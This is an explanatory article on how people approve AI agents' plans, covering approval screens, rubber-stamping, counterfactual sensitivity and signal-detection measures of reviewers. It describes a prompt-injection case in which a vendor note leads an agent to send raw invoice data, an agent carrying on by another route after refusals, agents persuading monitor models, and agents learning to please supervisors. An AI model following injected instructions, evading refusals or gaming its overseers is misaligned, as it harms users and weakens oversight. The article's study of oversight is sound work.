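# Considering the opposite, premortems and devil's advocacy as safeguards when people approve AI plans

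## How a person approves an AI agent's plan

Considering the opposite, the premortem and devil's advocacy are techniques for bringing out the case against a proposal before anyone commits to it. Considering the opposite means asking, before a judgment is final, how it could be wrong or what one would think if the evidence pointed the other way. In a premortem, planners suppose that their plan has already failed and explain why. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe themselves. Psychologists and management researchers have tested these techniques mostly on decisions that people make about their own or their colleagues' plans. AI has made another kind of decision common, in which an AI system draws up a plan and a person, the approver, accepts or refuses it. Approvers often give such requests little scrutiny, which has renewed interest in the older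 techniques.

### Agents and the approval point

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, rather than only answering questions as a simple chatbot does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. In Anthropic's example, an agent processes photos of receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each one, picks out the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it lacks this figure, then stop and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive.

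The approval point is the moment when an agent stops and waits for a yes or no. With the hotel bill, the agent stops because the model has detected that it is missing information. Agents also stop when the software around the model, called the harness, forces them to. For example, a harness might require the user's confirmation before the agent submits any expenses. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a set of technical limits on the files and networks that a program can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the standard settings let Codex edit files and run commands freely in the user's working folder. It has to ask before it edits files elsewhere, uses the network, or calls any outside tool labeled "destructive".

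A rule of this kind applies even when the model detects no problem, but it covers only the kinds of action its author anticipated. The model's own questions can cover anything, but only if the model detects the problem.

### Approving one action and approving a plan

A permission prompt is a request to approve one action, such as running a command or sending an email. In plan approval, the agent lists the steps it intends to take before it begins, and a single approval lets it start on all of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 paused for approval while running. Most of the 15 asked about single commands or calls. Devin, a coding agent, asked its user to approve a plan first and the finished code changes later.

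A command is concrete, so someone with the right expertise can in principle work out what it will do, but the prompt often gives them little help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Some prompts do not even show the command. In one experiment on approval designs, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the "conventional" screen left out the action's details, the relevant policy, the history and the consequences. Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays, such as previews of file changes and outlines of plans, accompany the rarer kinds of request.

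A plan is easier to follow than a string of commands but gives less detail. Because none of the steps have happened yet, the approver has to judge whether they would achieve the goal and what else they would disrupt. Much of that depends on facts about the approver's own organisation that the plan may leave out.

Refusing a plan sends the whole approach back while it is still easy to change, whereas refusing a permission prompt closes off one route, and the agent may look for another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports an interview with a practitioner who refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by a different approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

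Anthropic argues for plan approval because a long task can require dozens of actions, and users sometimes tune out repeated requests to approve them. Plan approval replaces those requests with one decision about the overall strategy, which is where Anthropic finds users tend to want a say. That decision matters more than the approval of a single command, because a careless yes lets through everything that follows from the plan.

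### Approval designs in use in 2026

The most familiar design is the confirmation. In ChatGPT, a card describes the app and the proposed action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the answers a user may see: deny, allow once, allow this action and future low-risk ones, or always allow. Actions that may need review include sending a message, deleting a record and making a purchase. A user who chooses "always allow" approves later actions without seeing them, but this option is unavailable for actions that require additional safety review.

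In a supervised mode, the person watches while the agent works. The ChatGPT agent of 2025 had a "watch mode" that required the user's oversight on sensitive tasks. It could also ask for feedback and, in some cases, go ahead without getting any, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry. ChatGPT Work, a newer OpenAI agent, operates its own browser, which the user can watch live. It also stops for approval before it submits a form, buys something or changes a setting, according to Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You*.

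Plan review is now a standard feature of coding agents. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model reads files and explores, then writes a plan, and the harness normally blocks edits to the user's code until the user accepts the plan. The user has three main options: approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but check each edit by hand, or keep planning. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. The equivalent in xAI's *Plan Mode* lets the user comment on single lines or ask for changes. The approval screen appears even if the plan is empty.

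A fourth design takes the person out of most decisions about individual actions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans from August 14, 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). OpenAI offers a similar reviewer as an option in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven, only three of which ended with a question to the user.

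Automatic review makes plan approval more important. xAI's agent still presents its plan for review when the user has switched on automatic approval for everything else. In Claude Code, the first option on the plan screen accepts the plan and starts auto mode. Approving the plan may then be the last decision a person makes before the work is done.

### Overreliance, automation bias and approval fatigue

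Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right, which an approver who refuses everything will often do. Automation bias leads to overreliance because people give an automated system's output too much weight and stop looking for evidence against it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the state in which people who have clicked "approve" many times no longer pay close attention to what they are approving, and reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its prompts. A person can show automation bias on the first request of the day, before fatigue sets in.

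Inattentive approval is common, at least among programmers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, from reading sensitive files to running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

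These are volunteers' self-reports, and they don't establish why people approve so readily. Some may have learned from experience that the agent is usually right. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. These causes may also build on each other over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI systems weakens the skills people need to oversee them.

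Plan approval should reduce fatigue because it involves fewer requests, but it is much less clear that it helps with automation bias. A developer who writes as crisu83 describes how a reader handles a plan with fifteen numbered steps and a section on risks that will never materialise. The reader skims the headings, checks that the first and last steps sound right, and approves. This is one person's account, but it fits with another of Wu and colleagues' results, that 51% of their respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Approvers can at least test code, but they have little besides plausibility to judge a plan by.

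By default, a proposal tends to contain only the case for its plan, so an approver who wants to refuse has to come up with the case against it on their own. The agent has read the files and compared the options, but the approver has seen only the outcome and would have to redo part of the delegated work to check it properly. If the proposal mentions no alternatives, the approver will naturally compare the plan with doing nothing, and almost any competent plan looks better than that. Refusing also delays the work immediately, whereas the harm from a bad approval comes later and may fall on someone else.

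Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it built the model that reviews actions in auto mode. Its engineers removed the agent's own messages from the reviewing model's input so that the agent could not persuade it to make a bad decision. When they left in both those messages and the results of the agent's tool calls, the reviewer did worse on a test set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The set is small, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the messages from that of the tool results. Still, a person who reviews a plan has to rely mostly on the agent's own account, which is the situation Anthropic's engineers tried to avoid.

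### An example: the storage plan

The following example is invented. A firm tells an AI agent to cut its storage bill by 30%. The agent looks through the firm's bills, compares providers and comes back with a proposal:

> I propose to move seven years of customer records to a cheaper provider, which will cut the storage bill by 30%. On Friday evening I will start copying the records, on Saturday I will check the copies against the originals, and on Sunday I will switch the firm's systems to the new provider. Staff will be able to work as usual on Monday.

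The same proposal could come with a statement of objections, the part that lists the alternatives the agent rejected and the strongest objections to the plan it chose. The plan would stay the same, and the agent would add:

> I considered compressing the records and deleting old logs, but rejected both because neither would save enough. The main objection to the move is that recovering the firm's records from the new provider will take longer than it does now.

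Neither version mentions that a contract requires the records to stay in the country. The cheaper provider would store them abroad, so the firm would breach the contract by the end of the weekend.

The first version gives the approver a price, a timetable and no reason to hesitate. The second gives them specific points to question, which is why requiring such statements is appealing. They can ask whether compression and deletion together would save enough, and they may refuse because restoration is slow if the firm often needs old records quickly. The second version doesn't help them with the contract, though. They will catch that problem only if they already know about the clause and think to ask where the new provider keeps its data. They also can't tell from the proposal whether the agent never found the contract or read it and left it out.

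## What makes an approval more than a formality

The approver of the storage plan could say yes after two seconds or after an afternoon with the firm's contracts, and the agent would start copying records on Friday either way. The two approvals differ in counterfactual sensitivity, which means that the approver would have refused the plan had it been bad in a way that matters to them. Rubber-stamping is approval without this sensitivity. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) defines a rubber stamp in almost the same way, as "approval invariant to content".

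An approval can be sensitive to one defect but not another. If the approver would have refused the storage plan had it saved only 10%, their approval is sensitive to the size of the saving. It is not sensitive to the country where the provider keeps the records, because this plan sends them abroad and the approver still said yes.

### From knowledge to control

The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person S knows a statement p only if four conditions hold:

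1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe p.
4. If p were true, S would believe p.

The last two are subjunctive conditionals, which describe what would happen in other circumstances. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the third as a claim about situations where p is false but which are close to the real one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a television viewer who sees Roger Federer serving for the Wimbledon title and switches off, sure that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the channel is showing last year's final. Federer goes on to win, so the belief is true, and the viewer had good grounds for it, but he would have believed the same if Federer had lost.

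According to Becker and Black's *The resilience of sensitivity*, Nozick called the third condition "variation" and the fourth "adherence". Both apply to approvals if we replace p with "the plan is good" and believing with accepting. Variation then means that the approver would refuse a bad plan, which is counterfactual sensitivity. Adherence means that they would accept a good one.

In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza applied a similar test to actions. They argued that people are morally responsible for what they do when they have "guidance control" over it. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that the same process would lead the person to act differently in a suitable range of cases where they had good reasons to. The process must also be the person's own, and not the work of a hypnotist.

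*Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) distinguishes recognising a reason from reacting to it. An agoraphobic person may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to go out. Approvers can fail in either way. They may not know about a clause requiring records to stay in the country, or they may know about it and approve the plan anyway because the finance director wants the saving this quarter. A statement of objections could help in the first case but would help less in the second.

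Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on both theories to explain "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. They set two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to changes in temperature but not to changes in humidity alone.

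### From the system to the approver

The tracking condition concerns the behaviour of a whole system, which for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven includes the human operators as well as the machine. Counterfactual sensitivity concerns one person's answer, so a system can meet the tracking condition even when the approver's answer isn't counterfactually sensitive. For example, an agent that reads the contract and drops the foreign provider on its own makes the system responsive to the firm's reasons, but the approval is still a formality if the approver accepts whatever the agent proposes.

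The test also counts only the approver's own reasons, including those they have because of their job. The tracking condition is broader, because a system can satisfy it by responding to the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even where it does not follow those of the person operating it.

Mercury is also in contact with the air, whereas an approver often has only the agent's description of the plan. If the agent would have described a bad plan in the same reassuring words, even a careful reader would have accepted it. Their approval then lacks counterfactual sensitivity, although they did nothing wrong. Philosophers say that a disposition is "masked" when something prevents it from showing, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Becker and Black describe an argument that many standard counterexamples to Nozick have this structure. For approvals, masking means that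 sensitivity depends on the proposal as well as the approver, so a more informative proposal can create it without any change in the approver. That is the main hope behind statements of objections, and it depends on whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones.

### Five difficult approvers

An approver who has seen only good plans and never refused one has the same record as a rubber-stamper, yet her approvals may all be sensitive, meaning that she would have refused a bad plan. The 93% acceptance rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's prompts therefore cannot show by itself how many approvals were rubber stamps. To find out, someone has to show the approver a bad plan, as experiments with seeded flaws do. Her sensitivity may not last, though. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) discusses "learned carelessness", which can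 develop when a system works reliably and inattention has no bad consequences for some time.

Another approver rolls a die and refuses a third of all plans. He will stop some bad ones, but whether a plan is bad makes no difference to his answer. Probabilities make this easy to state, and Becker and Black note that the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has recast Nozick's condition in that form. For the man with the die,

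P(refuse | bad plan) = P(refuse | good plan) = 1/3.

A sensitive approver has a high value on the left and a low one on the right. Someone who refuses everything has 1 on both sides, which satisfies variation but fails adherence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that an approval screen has not succeeded if it reduces unsafe approvals by getting people to reject everything.

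A third approver refuses the storage plan because she has never heard of the provider. Her refusal keeps the firm from breaching its contract, since the provider stores the records abroad, but she would have approved a famous provider that also stored them abroad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier with the same fault. It sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. Varying the two features separately exposes such a pattern. Lumbroso proposes a test like this for the records that AI agents keep of their decisions. A tester changes something that, according to the record, should reverse the choice, then something that should not, and reruns the agent each time. A tester can do the same with people by preparing several versions of a plan, although people remember the earlier versions,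 unlike an agent, which can start afresh.

An approver might be prepared to refuse a bad plan but use software that would ignore her refusal. Fischer describes a similar case, in which a driver steers his car to the right, unaware that the steering is broken and that the car would have gone right whatever he did. Fischer says the driver has guidance control but lacks "regulative control", the power to make the car go elsewhere, and argues that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. On this view, the approver's yes is a real judgment, and others can fairly ask her to account for it. But it protects nobody, since the plan would go ahead regardless. Sterz and colleagues call choices of this kind "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work.

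The hardest case is the approver who has come to trust an agent and, after a thousand good plans, accepts the next one without reading it. That may be quite reasonable, and Sterz and colleagues themselves say it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system performs reliably. But this approver would have accepted a bad plan in the same way.

Nozick's critics have made a similar point. Becker and Black list knowledge based on past experience among the cases that his sensitivity condition seems to handle badly. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, and one popular replacement is "safety". A belief is safe if it is true in all the nearby situations in which the person holds it. By analogy, the trusting approver's yes is safe as long as the agent could not easily have produced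 a bad plan.

However, that safety comes entirely from the agent, and the same plans would go ahead if nobody asked him. A theory of knowledge can perhaps let a person rely on a source in this way, but an approval step is meant to add a check that the source does not already provide. The objection is therefore much stronger against Nozick's theory than against this use of it.

The trusting approver may still exercise judgment in deciding whether to delegate. If he would withdraw his trust as soon as the agent's record got worse, that decision is sensitive even though his individual approvals are not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who by default follow their collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot's responsibility can then depend on whether he properly checked his working environment beforehand. It would be more accurate to say that the trusting approver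 delegated once and reviews the arrangement from time to time than to say that he approved a thousand plans.

### Which defects an approver should catch

No approver would notice everything that could be wrong with a plan. Philosophers who defend the "relevant alternatives" theory of knowledge face the same difficulty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who knows by sight that a phone is an iPhone 6S must be able to tell it from an iPhone 7, but perhaps not from a counterfeit. Defenders of the theory struggle to explain what makes an alternative relevant, and this is its weak point.

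A sensible list of defects for an approver to catch has to reflect how much harm each would do as well as how easily it could occur. Closeness to the actual situation, the usual guide in theories of knowledge, covers only how easily a defect could occur. The smallest change that would make the storage plan bad might be a saving of 28% instead of 30%. An approver could catch that every time and still let through a breach of contract that loses the firm its largest customer.

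The phrase "a way that matters to the approver" is also ambiguous. It is better to include anything the approver would object to if they knew of it. If the phrase covered only what they have in mind when they decide, an approver who had never thought about where the records will be stored would pass the test because of that ignorance. Philosophers draw a related distinction between motivating reasons, the considerations a person takes themselves to be acting on, and normative reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not the person has noticed them. The contract gives the approver a normative reason to refuse even if they have never read it.

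*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, such as a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. Other defects appear only across several plans. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles the correspondence of a research-group leader and declines some meeting requests. Each refusal in a given week is reasonable, because the slot is full or the topic is marginal, but most of the declined requests come from students who want supervision. The leader would never have agreed to that pattern, yet she could have missed it even if she had carefully approved every decision.

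Baum and colleagues conclude that people who use agents need "anticipatory oversight" as well as the power to intervene. Before the agent starts, the person in charge writes a "normative agenda" stating its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did over a longer period and revises the agenda. The inspection can reveal commitments she had never written down, such as the priority she gives to her students.

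In the storage example, an agenda could require the agent to stop and consult the legal department before it moves customer records to another country, so the approver would not need to remember the clause. But the method covers only what somebody has foreseen or learned from an earlier inspection. Baum and colleagues also accept that it can turn into "oversight theatre", in which agendas and inspection reports satisfy a regulator but change nothing. They therefore apply a counterfactual test to the method itself, requiring that the agent's behaviour change when the agenda changes.

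### Whether sensitivity is necessary

To be more than a formality, an approval must be sensitive to the plan's quality. If an approver would have accepted the plan however bad it was, removing them would change only how long the process takes and whose name is on the form.

Approval can also give the agent permission and identify someone who must answer for the result. An insensitive approval can still record consent, but that does not make it a safeguard. Baum and colleagues defend a strong version of the second function. They argue that a person who deploys an agent owes an explanation for any harm that it was their role to guard against, even if they were not at fault. But they base this duty on the person's earlier opportunity to take precautions, and clicking "approve" does little to provide one. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should match their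 ability and authority to control the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that holding people legally responsible without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

Another reply is that the mere prospect of review may lead an agent, or its developers, to produce better plans. This could work for a while, but only as long as the approver seems likely to refuse a bad plan. Lumbroso observes that an agent which learns what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task". If the supervisor accepts everything, the agent learns that any plan will do.

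### Whether sensitivity is enough

Sterz and colleagues say that effective oversight requires the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Counterfactual sensitivity does not guarantee all of these.

Understanding the plan helps make an approval more than a formality. A clerk who approves plans when a good screening program shows a green light, and refuses them when it shows a red one, is sensitive to every defect the program detects, although he understands nothing about the plans. This stops bad plans, which is what matters to a defender of sensitivity, but the program could stop them without him. A person who understands the plan can also catch defects the program wasn't built to detect. It is unclear how often approvers of agents' plans can reach that understanding. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a simple question,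 such as why an agent chose a particular tool, can be unanswerable in practice.

Authority is a separate requirement, as the ignored refusal shows. Writing it into the definition, by counting a refusal only if it stops the plan, would blur two problems with different remedies. An approver who cannot see the flaw needs better information, while one whose refusals have no effect needs different software. Authority also involves more than a veto. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, it includes the power to modify a plan, pause the work, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. Someone who can only say yes or no may accept a plan with a known flaw because the alternative is no plan at all.

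Time is less clearly a separate requirement. Approvers need it because hurried people miss things, but an expert who spots a fatal flaw in five seconds has had long enough. Sterz and colleagues count even a split-second lunge for a stop button as a real decision. An approver who has to telephone the legal department needs longer, again because they would not find the defect without the call.

A different problem is that the definition refers to what matters to the approver, even if the approver's intentions are bad. A manager who hopes to sell the customer records might refuse every plan that protects them, and his approvals would be fully sensitive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the same consequence for their own account, under which a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control.

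Conflicts of interest are usually milder than that. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must pick the strongest candidates and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. Mitchell and colleagues note that people who use agents are in a similar position, since they must oversee the system while using it to pursue their own goals. The person who must approve the storage plan may well also have to cut the bill by 30%.

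## Measuring whether reviewers refuse bad plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026. Like the company's earlier figure of 93%, it combines the rate at which people approve sound requests with the rate at which they approve flawed ones. If p is the share of requests that are flawed, then

approval rate = (1 − p) × P(approve | sound) + p × P(approve | flawed).

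Suppose 2% of the prompts are dangerous. A user who refuses all of those and 1% of the rest approves about 97% of all prompts, and so does a user who refuses 3% of them without reading any. To tell these users apart, someone has to know which prompts were dangerous.

A seeded flaw is a known defect that a tester places in a proposal to see whether the reviewer catches it. For the storage plan, a tester could write two versions that differ only in where the new provider keeps the records, and give each version to a different group of approvers, all of whom can consult the firm's contracts. If both groups approve equally often, their approvals are not sensitive to that defect. The difference between the two approval rates measures counterfactual sensitivity, which concerns what an approver would have done with a bad plan. The result describes a group or one person's series of decisions, because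 nobody can observe what an approver would have done with the other version at the same moment. It also covers only the kinds of defect that the tester seeded.

The test needs to include the sound version of a plan as well as the flawed one, because a reviewer that objected to everything would do very well on a test that did not measure false positives. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes one such test of AI reviewers, with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, and acknowledges this limitation.

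### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's discrimination, which is how well they tell flawed plans from sound ones, from their criterion, which is how ready they are to refuse any plan. Refusing a flawed plan is a hit, and refusing a sound one is a false alarm.

The theory assumes that each plan gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Flawed plans look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, so some sound plans look worse than some flawed ones. The reviewer refuses whenever the suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of plan, two formulas recover the discrimination, d′, and the criterion, c:

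d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who refuses 84% of flawed plans and 16% of sound ones therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell flawed plans from sound ones. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to refuse plans, and a negative c means they refuse readily. A reviewer who rolls a die to refuse a third of all plans has a d′ of 0 and a c of 0.43.

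A single accuracy score can hide opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses two AI models that scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call an outside tool. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have. The other called it most of the time, often when it should not have. The models distinguished cases that needed the tool from those that didn't about equally well, but the first needed to call it more often and the second less often.

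Likewise, an approver with a high c needs a reason to refuse more often, while one with a low d′ needs more expertise or better information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats human oversight as a detection task, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible from whether the person can notice them. An approver may therefore have a low d′ because the screen doesn't show the relevant cues.

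*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a reviewer's best criterion depends on how rare errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. It describes overreliance as using a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. This explains only part of the problem, because a reviewer who can't see the flaws will also accept bad output, whatever their criterion.

Small tests need a correction because z is infinite when a reviewer catches every seeded flaw. Testers usually add half a hit and one extra trial, so five catches out of five count as 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

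### Four approval screens compared

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* provides numbers for a worked example. In the paper's main scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

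The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. The conventional prompt had a short description of the action. A more detailed prompt added the exact content of the call. The chronological log added the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent had done. The consequence display held the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. Volunteers had to judge for themselves whether that effect broke the instruction. Each volunteer decided on six benign and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

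| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| More detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

Both d′ and c can be calculated from the approval counts. With the conventional prompt, people refused 45.0% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of benign ones. The z-scores for these rates are −0.126 and −1.383. Their difference gives a d′ of about 1.26, and c is (0.126 + 1.383)/2, or about 0.75. These people could tell the requests apart to some extent but were reluctant to refuse.

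Most of the gain came from added information. Switching from the conventional prompt to the log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points and raised d′ by 0.35. Organising the same facts around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by a further 8.3 points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so reorganising the facts may have had no effect.

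Much of the improvement also came from a change of criterion, as people became readier to refuse. If the consequence display had lowered c to 0.19 but left d′ at 1.26, people would have refused about 67% of unsafe requests and 21% of benign ones. They refused 76% and 14%. Greater readiness to refuse therefore accounts for about 22 points of the 31-point rise in refusals of unsafe requests. Better discrimination accounts for the rest and for the lower rate of refusals of benign requests. The change in discrimination is less certain than the change in criterion. Even treating all the decisions as independent, which overstates the precision, gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 1.1 for the rise in d′.

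The lower criterion was still useful because these people had been approving more than half of the unsafe requests. But a plain warning might have had some of the same effect, and it would not have helped anyone tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

The consequence display also didn't help with the violations that were hardest to see, which depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the display. Many plans have flaws of this kind, where the harm becomes apparent only when someone connects one step with another.

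Speed and confidence are poor substitutes for d′. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a screen that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A statement of objections could easily have the same effect, so approvers' reports that it helped them would be weak evidence that it did.

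### Refusals in Claude Code

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, and suggests that people scrutinise plans more. They may, but Anthropic gives no figures on which plans were bad, so the 39% rejection rate does not show whether users are rejecting the bad ones.

Suppose one plan in ten is bad. Users who refuse 90% of the bad plans and a third of the good ones will reject 39% overall, with a d′ of about 1.7. Users who refuse 39% of both bad and good plans will have the same overall rejection rate, but a d′ of 0. Refusing a plan takes little effort, since it can send the agent back to planning. Some users probably refuse because the plan omits something they need, which is a good reason, and others because they have changed their minds about what they want.

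Anthropic used a seeded flaw to test how people review permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew that the study was about coding and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more earlier prompts.

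This is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97% approval rate, because everyone in the study faced a command they should have refused. But it gives a hit rate without a false-alarm rate. If the testers refused 3% of safe prompts, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts overall, their d′ was about 0.8. If they refused 10%, it was about 0.2, and they could barely tell a dangerous command from a safe one. Anthropic compares the testers with auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That is a far higher hit rate, but the comparison doesn't include how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked.

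The decline over the session fits the usual account of approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures for each stage come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and would then make up more of the late group. Without false-alarm rates at each stage, we also can't tell whether people became worse at spotting danger or less willing to refuse.

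### Wrong grades from a colleague or an AI

Reviewers may also catch one kind of error and miss another that is just as large. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Each teacher saw one student's exercise and a list marking its five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw an exercise with one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade and others that an AI had.

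When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI left a larger error in place. Their own grades were on average 1.58 points from the fair one, compared with 1.38 for teachers who thought it came from a colleague. After adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the grade was too lenient, the supposed source made no clear difference.

The fair grade was easy to work out from the list, yet teachers in every group left, on average, close to half or more of the original three-point error uncorrected. Some may have weighed the answers differently, which would make the remaining error look worse than it was. This affects the comparison between labels less, because each teacher saw a randomly assigned label.

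Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. That explanation is weak because the teachers answered questions about competence only after grading. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both the harsh and the lenient case.

The experiment cannot yield a d′ because no teacher saw a correct grade. A teacher who changed every grade would have looked vigilant. The experiment does show that a test with errors in only one direction can mislead. A reviewer of plans might question an agent that proposes to spend too much but accept one that proposes to cut too much, if the cuts look rigorous.

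### Detailed traces and AI reviewers

Organisations increasingly use AI models to check other models' work, and the same measurements apply to these AI reviewers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant. The restaurant either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, at least one of the customer reviews provided revealed this. The researchers varied the trace, the account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. Recommendations came with no trace, a short summary, a detailed walk through each requirement, or a longer version of that walk-through that also claimed to have double-checked the requirement at issue, even when the restaurant broke it.

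The reviewing models caught 99% of the flawed recommendations with no trace and all of them with the longest. They also wrongly refused 39% of the correct recommendations with no trace and 60% with the longest. Over the same range, c moved from −0.94 to −1.58, a stronger bias towards refusal, while d′, which measures the ability to tell good recommendations from bad, rose only slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68.

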